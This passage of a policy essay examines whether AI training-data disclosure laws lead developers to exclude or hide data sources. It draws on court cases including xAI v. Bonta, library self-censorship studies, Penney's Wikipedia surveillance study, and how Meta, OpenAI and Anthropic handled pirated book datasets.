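In this example, the law leads the developer to buy a license rather than exclude the source. Exclusion becomes the best choice only if a license is unavailable or costs more than $2 million, and the expected fine for concealment also exceeds $1 million. The first condition is easy to meet for hate speech or leaked documents, because thousands of anonymous forum users cannot sell a license together and no license would protect a company from public anger. The second is harder to meet at present, given how many leading developers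 have published vague summaries.

Disclosure affects only *p* in this comparison. The other terms depend on copyright law, public opinion and how readily people sue. A clear ruling that the use was fair, or a cap on damages, could reduce the loss from $100 million to less than $40 million. The developer would then keep the source even with a 50 percent chance of exposure. A policymaker who worries about the chill can therefore keep the disclosure and reduce the liability. A court ruling would not reduce the losses from a boycott or a government's displeasure.

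The model assumes that developers treat a small chance of a huge loss like a small but certain loss, which would be foolish for a nonprofit that one judgment could close. It also omits the conformity Penney describes. If data teams drop a source because respectable developers don't use it, they may not restore it when the liability is reduced.

### Booksellers, petition signers and cautious data

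The classic legal case about people who exclude material out of fear of punishment is *Smith v. California* (1959). The Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who faced jail for unread books would stock only those he had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful books that he had no time to read.

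The developer of a language model has even less chance than a bookseller of reading all its material, which can run to billions of documents. But the ordinance in *Smith* imposed liability, and its main American counterpart for developers is copyright law, which someone can infringe without knowing it. The Court required proof that the bookseller knew what he was selling. Nothing in the decision suggests that he should be able to hide the titles on his shelves. The ruling protected him by reducing the expected penalty and left unchanged the chance that customers would see the books.

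Youn (2013) uses two cases to introduce chilling effects that depend on private action, and one of them, *Doe v. Reed* (2010), concerned disclosure. People had signed a petition for a referendum in Washington State, and activists planned to publish their names once the state released them. The signers argued that this would expose them to harassment and that the risk deterred them from taking part in politics. The threat they described came from private opponents, who would rely on information released by the state. A disclosure law for training data would work the same way if it let rightsholders or angry customers see what a company had used.

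The Supreme Court rejected the signers' general challenge but left open the possibility that a particular group could avoid disclosure by showing a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. By that standard, a developer would need evidence of what happened to companies whose sources became known. The lawsuits over Books3 would be relevant evidence for books, but a developer would need other examples for hate speech or banned histories.

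Amanda Levendowski made the connection to AI in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018). She argued that the risk of infringement steers developers toward "biased, low-friction data", which is easy to get and unlikely to provoke a lawsuit. Her examples include emails that a federal agency released while investigating Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal; books old enough to be out of copyright, whose authors were disproportionately white, male and wealthy; and Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse but mostly men have written. Developers who rely on such sources avoid lawsuits, but their systems pick up the sources' biases.

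Levendowski's mechanism closely resembles the claim about disclosure, because in it legal fear affects what goes into a corpus, which in turn affects how a model behaves. But convenience explains much of the same pattern. Researchers used the Enron emails partly because hardly any other large collection of real business email was available. Large developers have also taken more legal risk than her argument would suggest. Within a few years they were training on much of the public web, and some used Books3. Her remedy again concerns liability, since she wanted courts to recognize more training as fair use so that developers could use better data without fear.

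### Forced reports on editorial choices

The law professor Eric Goldman made a broader case against compelled transparency in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022). He argued that laws requiring social media companies to explain how they moderate users' posts change the editorial decisions themselves. A publisher that must report its decisions to a regulator will make decisions that look good in the report. Officials also have to examine those decisions to check whether the report is accurate, and can second-guess them.

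Goldman's objection could extend to AI, because choosing which websites to train on is a little like editing. Its strength depends on how closely officials examine those choices, and the AI Office does not plan to check summaries against the training data. The objection would apply much more strongly if a regulator demanded a reason for each exclusion.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social network X challenged a California law that required companies to report on their content moderation policies in categories set by the state, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization. X argued that the reports would force it to take positions on controversial subjects. It also warned that penalties for misstating its policies would let the attorney general pressure platforms into changing editorial decisions, according to MediaPost's *California AG Battles X Corp. Over New Content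 Moderation Law*.

EPIC (2024), a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, argued that challengers to such laws must show an actual chilling effect from disclosure. X won on another ground. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome depended on how the judges classified the reports. The First Amendment, the American constitutional guarantee of free speech, also limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts apply one of three tests:

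- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** is an intermediate standard for commercial speech. The law has to advance a substantial interest directly and be no more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** is the most lenient. It allows the government to require factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

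A lower court had upheld the moderation law under *Zauderer*. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, decided that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. The judges suggested that a state could still make companies publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies, but they objected to making a company describe its conduct in politically charged categories chosen by the state. X therefore did not need to prove that it had changed, or would change, any moderation decision.

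### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Like X, it was one of Elon Musk's companies, and it named the same defendant, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the complaint centered on trade secrets, which xAI called "valuable precisely because they are not public". In January the company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement while the case continued.

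In its motion, xAI argued that the law takes private property without compensation, compels speech and is too vague to follow. The speech argument comes closest to the claim that disclosure changes what models learn. xAI pointed to a legislative analysis that described the bill as helping to "identify and mitigate biases" and contained a complaint about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". It inferred from this that California wanted to expose data sources to influence the views that models express. It also argued that the exemptions for security, aviation and defense systems favored some viewpoints over others.

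Only one sentence of the motion predicts that developers will exclude data, and it appears in the section on vagueness. xAI wrote that developers faced with an unclear law may disclose more than they have to or "eliminate certain datasets they fear that California may deem too 'bias[ed]'". This is a classic description of a chilling effect, but it is about developers in general. xAI did not write that it had removed a dataset, planned to remove one or had considered doing so.

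xAI supported its claims about trade secrets and the burden of compliance with declarations from two witnesses, but cited neither witness for its prediction about eliminated datasets. The harms it said it would suffer without an injunction were the loss of its speech rights and trade secrets, the advantage to competitors and the cost of compliance. It did not mention a less capable or less balanced Grok among them. xAI had already posted a limited summary "as a precaution", which it said revealed no trade secrets.

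The omission could have innocent explanations. The law had taken effect only 15 days before xAI filed the motion, so any effect on the company's data might not have appeared yet, although the governor had signed the law in September 2024. A company may also be reluctant to tell a state that it uses material the state might call biased. Still, xAI had a strong incentive to describe any harm to its own models and could have done so in sworn statements. The motion therefore amounts to little more than a hypothesis that disclosure leads developers to exclude material.

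#### The March ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He gave the example of a customer who, before relying on a model, wants to know whether it was trained on certain medical data.

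Bernal rejected the argument about bias. He noted that the complaint about data "riddled" with biases came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, not from a legislator or the text of the law. He found nothing in the statute that suggested a plan to regulate or censor models based on their data. Sokhansanj had similarly pointed out in January that the law doesn't require developers to report on bias or measures against it.

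The judge accepted that some people may choose or avoid models because of "perceived political biases in training datasets", and he considered that a legitimate use of the information. But a developer that expected a boycott might drop lawful material in advance, and a court that regarded the boycott as ordinary competition would not protect the developer. The ruling shows that the law probably does not target political content, but it leaves open whether customers' reactions could have much the same effect as a law that did.

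Bernal said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* standard because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not a likelihood. Further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than necessary.

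Bernal faulted xAI throughout the decision for its lack of specifics. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts show that, on the vagueness claim, he refused to decide how the law treats licensed systems because xAI had not alleged that it had any.

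#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that information to help consumers choose among AI models is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

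Several groups filed briefs supporting the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summaries to the ingredient list on a food label and emphasized that the law does not make developers hand over datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a brief that urges a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. The institute, which exists to defend free speech, concluded that this law doesn't appear to impose an undue burden on xAI's speech. Its position suggests that concern for free expression need not lead people to oppose such disclosure.

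The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether developers have done it. The group would see pressure to remove such material as a benefit of the law, though a virologist who needs a capable model might call the same removal a chilling effect. The general answers that developers have posted so far would not show whether a company had removed papers on dangerous viruses.

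The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. Its recent rulings offer support to both sides. In *X Corp.*, the judges thought a state could make companies publish their existing policies. The summaries are similar to those policies, and they do not require xAI to describe its data as biased or hateful. But Sokhansanj and Arnold find that courts have become less lenient toward requirements to disclose facts. The court could also uphold part of the law. In November it let California require companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

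Even if xAI loses the appeal, its suit can continue before Bernal, who said a fuller record might change the outcome. The company could then submit evidence about its own choices, for example that AB 2013 led its lawyers to reject a lawful dataset its engineers wanted.

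## What library research shows about readers and selectors

There is little evidence about what material AI companies reject, but librarians have been telling researchers since the 1950s which books they decided not to buy and why. Librarians who choose books and developers' data teams are both selectors, meaning they decide what goes into a collection. However, much of the best-known research on fear and reading is about readers, who may avoid a book because someone could find out they looked at it.

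### Why libraries keep borrowing records confidential

The American Library Association included readers' privacy in its first code of ethics in 1939. It adopted a policy on borrowing records in 1971, after Internal Revenue Service agents asked several public libraries who was borrowing books on explosives, which the agency then policed. The policy advises libraries to release records linking a person to a book only under a court order or similar legal demand. Nearly every state now has a law protecting such records.

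In the 1970s and 1980s, under its Library Awareness Program, the FBI sent agents to technical and university libraries, mostly in New York, to ask staff to report on readers from the Soviet bloc. The program became public in 1987, after librarians at Columbia University refused to cooperate. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then let the FBI ask a secret court for any business records, including a library's, and barred the library from telling the reader. The Justice Department said in 2003 that it had never used this power on a library. Librarians objected that readers could not know whether that was still true, and some libraries began deleting each loan record when the book came back.

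Librarians assumed that people who expect to be watched would avoid lawful books. They had little proof, because nobody can count the books that readers decided not to borrow.

### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The surveillance had gone on for years, but most people had just learned of it, so researchers could check whether the news changed what people read.

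Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied 48 English Wikipedia articles, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that matched terrorism-related words the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also had 415 online workers rate the topics from 1 to 5 on how likely they would be to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62, so the topics worried people only moderately.

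He then fitted one trend line to the monthly views before the leaks and another to those after them:

*Y*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × time + β<sub>2</sub> × intervention + β<sub>3</sub> × postslope + error

Here *Y*<sub>t</sub> is the number of views in month *t*, β<sub>0</sub> is the starting level, β<sub>1</sub> is the monthly trend before the leaks, β<sub>2</sub> is the sudden change in June 2013, and β<sub>3</sub> is the change in trend afterwards. A chilling effect should make β<sub>2</sub> negative, and a growing one should make β<sub>3</sub> negative too.

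| Wikipedia articles | Fall in views in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism-related articles | More than 30 percent | No significant change |
| The same without "Hamas" | 24 percent | Turned from growth to decline |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive | 26 percent | Turned from growth to decline |
| 23 articles on domestic security | 19 percent | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15 percent | No significant change |

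The articles on domestic security, mostly about government agencies, served as a comparison group because they attract similar readers but should not frighten them. They fell by only 7 percentage points less than the sensitive articles. Penney calls the comparison group's fall statistically insignificant in his text, but his appendix gives a p-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. When he corrected for the similarity of neighboring months, the comparison group's fall shrank to 7 percent and was no longer significant, while the sensitive articles still fell by 25 percent, so the gap between the two groups grew from 7 to 18 points.

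The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, used Penney's analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to rebut it. In his *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that views of the 48 articles had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the leaks. The Boston Marathon bombing in April was a likely cause of the peak, since it sent readers to articles such as "car bomb". Salzberg also complained that Penney had ignored the dip in Wikipedia's traffic each summer, when students are on vacation.

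Another weakness is that Penney counted only desktop views, as The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) had noted. According to Salzberg, the mobile share of Wikipedia's views rose from about 12 percent to 32 percent over the period. After roughly adjusting for this and adding data up to 2018, he found no long-term decline.

The move to phones was gradual, so it can help explain a slow decline but not a sudden fall in one month. It should also have affected the comparison articles. The bombing is harder to dismiss because it raised interest in the articles Penney was studying, and that interest was bound to fade. Penney's results are therefore reasonable evidence of a short-term chill of uncertain size, but poor evidence of a permanent one. The judge who dismissed Wikimedia's suit noted that the data ended in August 2014, before the foundation had sued,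 according to Data Center Dynamics' *Judge dismisses Wikimedia case against NSA over Upstream surveillance*.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, ran a similar test on Google searches. The 2015 version of their paper covers 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, some from Google's most popular searches of 2013, and some from a list of embarrassing topics that young professionals wrote at the researchers' request. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get someone into trouble with the government, friends or others. The statistical model gave each term, country and week its own baseline, so it measured whether searches for sensitive terms fell relative to searches for the other terms after the leaks.

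Searches for terms with an above-average chance of causing trouble with the government fell by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, where the average term scored 13. Marthews and Tucker describe this as a fall of roughly 10 percent. In the United States alone, the fall was 3.3 points. Americans did not search less for terms that might cause trouble with a friend, but people in other countries did. Marthews and Tucker repeated the test with a false date in June 2012 and found no effect, which suggests that the season did not cause the fall.

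Google publishes only an index of searches, not the number, so nobody can tell how many searches disappeared. The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called the change "small but definite" but said it was "a wild exaggeration" to report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Salzberg noted that the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in one analysis in a later version of the paper, which controlled for more variables.

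In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker argue that studies like these allow the debate to move on from whether surveillance has a chilling effect to what to do about it. That seems right for a modest short-term effect on readers, but a developer's position is quite different. Someone who skips an article on dirty bombs gives up a few minutes of reading to avoid the attention of an intelligence agency. A developer that gives up a dataset may lose money or a better model, and it can ask lawyers how large the danger is. The closest AI equivalent to the watched reader is a person who types a sensitive question into a chatbot and wonders who will see it, and publishing a list of training sources does not expose that person.

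Penney excluded Wikipedia's article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had caused enormous spikes in its traffic, to 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014. The larger spike came a year after the leaks. The 2014 war was longer, and anyone following the news had an innocent reason to look, but fear of surveillance did not keep people from an article they badly wanted to read. This is a useful hint about selectors because it fits the earlier model of a developer's decision, in which exposure leads developers to drop sources of middling value and keep the most valuable ones.

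### Librarians who avoid trouble

The classic study of cautious selectors followed a decade of anti-Communist campaigns. Mediavilla's *The War on Books and Ideas* describes how the California Library Association fought censorship attempts in schools, public libraries and the state legislature from 1946 to 1956. The sociologist Marjorie Fiske then spent two years studying how the state's librarians chose books, according to *The Fiske Report* in In the Library with the Lead Pipe.

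Fiske interviewed 204 school and public librarians and administrators. *Potential Collection Development Bias* reports that almost two-thirds of the librarians involved in selection told her they might not buy a book because it or its author was controversial. Nearly a fifth said they habitually avoided such material. Fiske distinguished this conscious censorship from a subconscious kind, in which librarians did not realize they were censoring.

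Fiske's book (1959) also describes how librarians built restrictions into routine procedures, often before anyone had complained. For example, if a library orders only what certain review journals recommend, no one has to reject a controversial novel that the journals ignored. A developer's blocklists and quality filters can work the same way. The data team might honestly tell an interviewer that it had never dropped a source out of fear, even if the person who wrote the blocklist years earlier had been afraid.

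Fiske's figures are based on what librarians said and don't measure what their libraries held. A librarian who had once passed over a single novel counted the same as one who had passed over a hundred, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how many books were missing. Her respondents had also just lived through a period when suspected disloyalty could end a career.

Later surveys found similar caution. In 2008, the trade magazine *School Library Journal* surveyed about 650 school librarians on self-censorship. Seventy percent said they would not buy certain controversial titles because they feared how parents would react, and 29 percent cited possible backlash from administrators. In the magazine's 2022 survey, nearly all respondents said they considered controversy at least sometimes when buying books.

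These answers are also self-reported. Librarians who feel strongly about censorship may be more likely to reply, which could inflate the figures, while some who avoid controversial books may be too embarrassed to admit it. A librarian who considers possible controversy may still buy the book. Some rejections are also not chilling effects, since 23 percent of the librarians in the 2008 survey said they had turned down books because of their own objections.

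Some researchers check library catalogs instead of relying on what librarians say. In *Moving Toward a Method to Test for Self-Censorship by School Library Media Specialists* (2002), Ken Coley searched the holdings of Texas high schools for 20 controversial young adult books. He concluded that more than 80 percent of the schools showed signs of self-censorship. But his method can't determine why a school lacks a book. The school might have had little money, no student might have asked for the book, or the librarian might have preferred another novel.

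Kirsten Slungaard Mumma's *Politics and Children's Books* (2022) examined a much larger sample, the library collections of 6,631 public schools. Schools in conservative areas held fewer books with LGBTQ content or about racism, and more Christian fiction. Schools exposed to attempts to remove books during the 2021–22 school year acquired fewer new LGBTQ titles afterwards.

Mumma's result is the closest library research comes to measuring a chilling effect on selectors, because a challenge to one book appears to have affected purchases of others. But challenges do not happen at random. A community where parents organize against library books may also have a new school board, a smaller budget or a librarian who shares the parents' views, and any of these could affect purchases. The librarians were also reacting to actual complaints, whereas the argument about AI is that developers will react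 to complaints they only expect.

### Public catalogs and the threat of punishment

Most libraries let anyone search their catalogs for a particular title. No disclosure law requires AI developers to be that specific. Libraries across the United States hold the books that people most often try to ban, and list them openly. Their catalogs would contain hardly any of these books if visibility were enough to make selectors drop them. In the earlier model's terms, the chance that outsiders learn of a library's holdings is already close to 100 percent. The chance that someone acts on that knowledge varies, as does the damage they can do.

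In 2022, Missouri made it a crime for school staff to provide students with visually explicit sexual material, punishable by up to a year in jail. Within a few months, according to the writers' organization PEN America, school districts had removed nearly 300 titles, including art books and graphic novels about the Holocaust, although the law exempted works of artistic or educational value. The catalogs had been public all along, and districts removed the books when keeping them put staff at risk of prosecution. The librarians' problem closely resembles the bookseller's in *Smith v. California*, since a librarian who might go to jail over one picture has good reason to remove the whole book.

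In October 2021, however, Matt Krause, a Texas state legislator, sent school districts a list of about 850 books, many of them on race or sexuality, and asked how many copies each district owned and what it had paid for them. The letter threatened no penalty, but a district in San Antonio soon pulled more than 400 titles for review. The district was responding to a demand for information, as developers would be under a disclosure law. But Krause had chosen the titles himself and held public office, so school officials could guess what he thought of the books and what might follow. A form that asks every developer for its largest sources conveys much less disapproval than a politician's list of suspect titles.

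The two cases suggest that the threat of punishment matters more than visibility, but that a threat can be implicit. Visibility also makes threats easier to carry out. Activists can search a school's catalog for every title on a list they found online, which is much easier than checking the shelves. Such a search requires a catalog organized by title, which the EU's public summaries do not provide.

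Selectors can also restrict access to a contested book instead of excluding it. Some librarians buy the book but keep it behind the desk, where readers have to ask for it. A developer can do something similar by training a model on hateful or dangerous text and then tuning it to refuse certain requests. In both cases the material is included, but users may struggle to reach it.

### Written policies for choosing and keeping books

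Librarians have protections that developers lack. The American Library Association's Library Bill of Rights says libraries should offer material presenting all points of view and should not remove it because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval". The document has no legal force, but a librarian under pressure can cite it, and the association offers advice and support.

The association also urges each library to adopt a written selection policy, approved by its governing board. A policy usually explains who chooses the books, what the collection is for and which criteria apply, such as accuracy, reviews, demand and the balance of the collection. When a parent asks why the library bought a book, the librarian can point to criteria the board approved before any complaint. The institution is then responsible for the decision, and the parent's dispute is with the board.

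Under a reconsideration procedure, a person who objects to a book typically fills in a form asking what they object to and whether they have read the whole book. A committee then reads the book and judges it by the selection policy. The book normally stays available during the review, and either the library's director or its board makes the final decision. The procedure gives the public a real way to object, but it also takes time and effort, so a single angry phone call is less likely to get books removed.

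Dianne McAfee Hopkins surveyed secondary schools across the United States about challenges in the late 1980s and found that challenged books were more likely to survive where the school had followed a written policy. The policy may not be the reason, since schools that follow their policies may differ in other ways, such as having more confident principals. In the San Antonio case, the district removed hundreds of books before they had been reviewed, which reconsideration procedures are meant to prevent.

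The protection is also weaker when librarians decide what to order, which is where Fiske found the most cause for concern. A reader can file a form objecting to a book on the shelf, and the book's defenders can attend the hearing. If the librarian never orders the book, there is no form or hearing, and usually no record. A selection policy that requires a broad collection can reduce this problem, but only if someone checks what is missing.

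### How far the comparison extends to developers

Challenges to library materials mostly concern sex, race, religion and politics. They rarely involve copyright, because the library has usually bought its copy legally. The research is therefore more informative about how developers might treat offensive or politically contested text than about how they might treat books from shadow libraries, where the main threat is a lawsuit from a rightsholder.

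A school librarian is also far more exposed to pressure than most people who work on training data. Parents know the librarian's name and can complain to the principal, who may be able to fire the librarian. The librarian also gains almost nothing by buying a contested novel. A large developer profits from a better model, and it can hire lawyers and spread responsibility across many employees. These differences should make a developer harder to frighten. But copyright damages can reach sums that no school library would ever face, and a company can also lose customers and investors.

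The scale of the decision also matters. A developer that drops one website may lose less than a library that rejects one novel, because the same facts may remain elsewhere among trillions of words. But a developer can remove millions of documents at once by adjusting a filter, far more than a librarian could exclude by avoiding controversial books one at a time.

Librarians admitted to avoiding controversial books even though they are trained to resist pressure to do so. Data engineers have no comparable professional code, so an engineer who wants to keep a contested archive has to argue that it improves test scores or serves the company's interests. Developers could therefore give in more quickly once outsiders can identify the data they use. For now, most large companies reveal so little about their data that they need such a code less than librarians, whose every purchase appears in a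 public catalog.

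## How developers have responded to exposure

Among large AI companies, concealment is the easiest response to document, because anyone can compare what they published about their data before and after the copyright suits. Exclusion is harder to see from outside. The clearest cases of exclusion involve pirated books, and in at least one, the developer later bought print books instead.

### Saying less about the data

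Kandpal and colleagues believe that lawsuits made developers more secretive but "have not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices". They compared companies' disclosures about models released between 2020 and 2022 with later disclosures, and pointed out that even OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to describe their pretraining data in some detail. Researchers at some companies also told the team that they could not publish their work on data because of lawsuits.

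The claim about disclosure is easy to check against the published papers, but the claim about sourcing relies on testimony from people who could not inspect the closed corpora they were describing. The company researchers they quote were insiders, but are unnamed and spoke only about what they could publish. Still, EleutherAI's staff know many people who build these datasets and had no obvious reason to play down the effect of the lawsuits. Because EleutherAI promotes openly licensed text, it might have preferred to announce that the courts were pushing everyone toward such text.

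Meta's account of its training data shows the change most clearly.

| Model | What Meta published about the pretraining corpus |
|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Seven sources with the share of each, including 4.5 percent from books, which came from Project Gutenberg and Books3 |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 2 trillion tokens of publicly available online data, none of it from Meta's own products, with no sources named |
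| Llama 3 (2024) | About 15 trillion tokens, divided into general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, code, and other languages, with no sources named |
| Llama 4 (2025) | A mix of public data, licensed data and data from Meta's products, such as public Facebook and Instagram posts |

A group of authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman sued Meta over Books3 on July 7, 2023, eleven days before the company released Llama 2. Meta may have decided before the suit to stop naming its data sources, but it did not resume naming them afterward.

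The suit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, later revealed that Meta had kept using pirated books. Internal messages showed employees debating whether to download Library Genesis, one of the largest shadow libraries. In one email, a product manager called the library essential for matching the best models and listed ways to reduce the legal risk, including removing books clearly marked as pirated and not disclosing that Meta had trained on the library. According to the plaintiffs, Meta downloaded at least 80 terabytes in 2024, while the suit was under way, through Anna's Archive, which combines several shadow libraries.

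This evidence counts against the second premise, because a company under legal attack took more contested material and told the public less. But it can also support a version of the claim. If Meta was willing to use the library only if it could keep that secret, a disclosure rule it could not evade might have led it to leave the library out. The email does not show what Meta would have done if forced to name its sources.

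Meta has been slow to disclose its data even to the courts. In early 2025, it admitted withholding relevant documents until after the deadline for evidence, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. In a related case in September 2026, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge told its lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", as Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reported.

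OpenAI was disclosing less about its training data before any author sued it. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two book datasets, "Books1" and "Books2", with their sizes but not their origins. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Programmers had already sued the company over code, so legal concerns may have influenced that decision, but authors first sued three months later. Lawsuits therefore can't fully explain the decline in disclosure.

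The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies' transparency on 100 questions. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31. The researchers had changed the questions and the set of companies, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, although IBM, which scored 95, gave enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct its dataset. The scores measure what companies publish, so they can't show whether companies changed what they train on.

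### Why silence can be the cheaper choice

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* gives an economic reason for this pattern: full disclosure can lead to lawsuits, and in some cases criminal penalties, that cost far more than breaking the disclosure rule. In California, only public officials can seek the civil penalty for breaking that rule.

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors over pirated books, allows a rough comparison between copyright liability and fines for concealing training data. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per book, more than the $2,500 maximum for one violation of California's disclosure law. The state would need to prove 600,000 separate violations to reach the settlement's total of $1.5 billion. In the EU, a fine can reach 3 percent of annual turnover, or 1.2 billion euros for a developer with a turnover of 40 billion. Concealment there could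 cost as much as a large copyright settlement, but only if regulators discover it and impose a fine near the maximum.

The history of American food labels suggests what to expect if regulators don't check AI developers' disclosures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* reports that when the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI companies have more reason to hide their use of a shadow library than food companies had to hide their products' vitamin content.

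### What happened after developers named Books3

In its 2020 paper on the Pile, EleutherAI named Books3 and explained that its roughly 197,000 books came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. At first this disclosure led developers to include more controversial material, as the most optimistic of the rival claims would predict. Meta used Books3 to train its first LLaMA model and said so. Together AI, a start-up, then followed Meta's published recipe to build RedPajama, an open corpus that also contained Books3, and other companies trained on RedPajama.

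In the summer of 2023, the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance had Books3 removed from the website that hosted it. That August, the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that he had identified more than 170,000 of its titles, and the magazine soon published a database where authors could search for their own books. No public summary makes such a search possible, and Reisner could identify the titles only because EleutherAI had released the text itself.

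After Reisner's investigation, Bloomberg said it would not use Books3 to train future versions of BloombergGPT, its language model for finance. The company's paper on the model had listed the Pile among its training data. This is the best public example of the second premise: outsiders learned that a developer had used a controversial dataset and objected, and the developer dropped it. Bloomberg probably lost little by giving up the novels, since it wanted a model that could read financial news and company filings. That fits the earlier model of the decision, in which developers drop sources of middling or low value first.

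Naming the corpus also brought lawsuits. Authors who sued Nvidia in 2024 relied on its documentation, which listed the Pile as training data for a family of models. Authors who sued Apple in 2025 cited a document in which its researchers had named RedPajama. They would have had much less evidence against a company that had written only "publicly available data". Developers could learn from these cases either to avoid pirated books or to avoid naming them, and the evidence from Meta suggests that at least one chose the latter.

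Together AI released a second RedPajama dataset in October 2023 that contained only web pages. The company may have feared another dispute over books, but it also wanted about 30 trillion tokens, and only the web could supply that much text. Exposure led EleutherAI to move from openly defending the Pile to excluding disputed material from the Common Pile, but it still trained models and published the results.

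### Buying the books instead

Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021, at least five million books from Library Genesis that June, and two million more from a third pirate library in 2022. According to Judge William Alsup's 2025 ruling in *Bartz*, the company later became less willing to train on pirated books "for legal reasons". In early 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to acquire books on a huge scale. Turvey contacted publishers about licenses but did not pursue the talks. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often secondhand. It cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

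Anthropic replaced one source of books with another, so it did not exclude the material. The purchases were not quite licensing either, since authors earn nothing from secondhand sales. Anthropic began buying the books before authors sued it in August 2024, and before either disclosure law took effect. Fear of liability was enough to change how it obtained books, even while the public knew almost nothing about its data. A disclosure law might have made the company switch sooner by making its earlier source more likely to be discovered.

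Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use and that Anthropic could lawfully scan the copies it had bought. He also found that it had infringed copyright by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a permanent "central library", according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). A trial on damages could have cost the company hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and claims had been filed for about 91 percent of them by then, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

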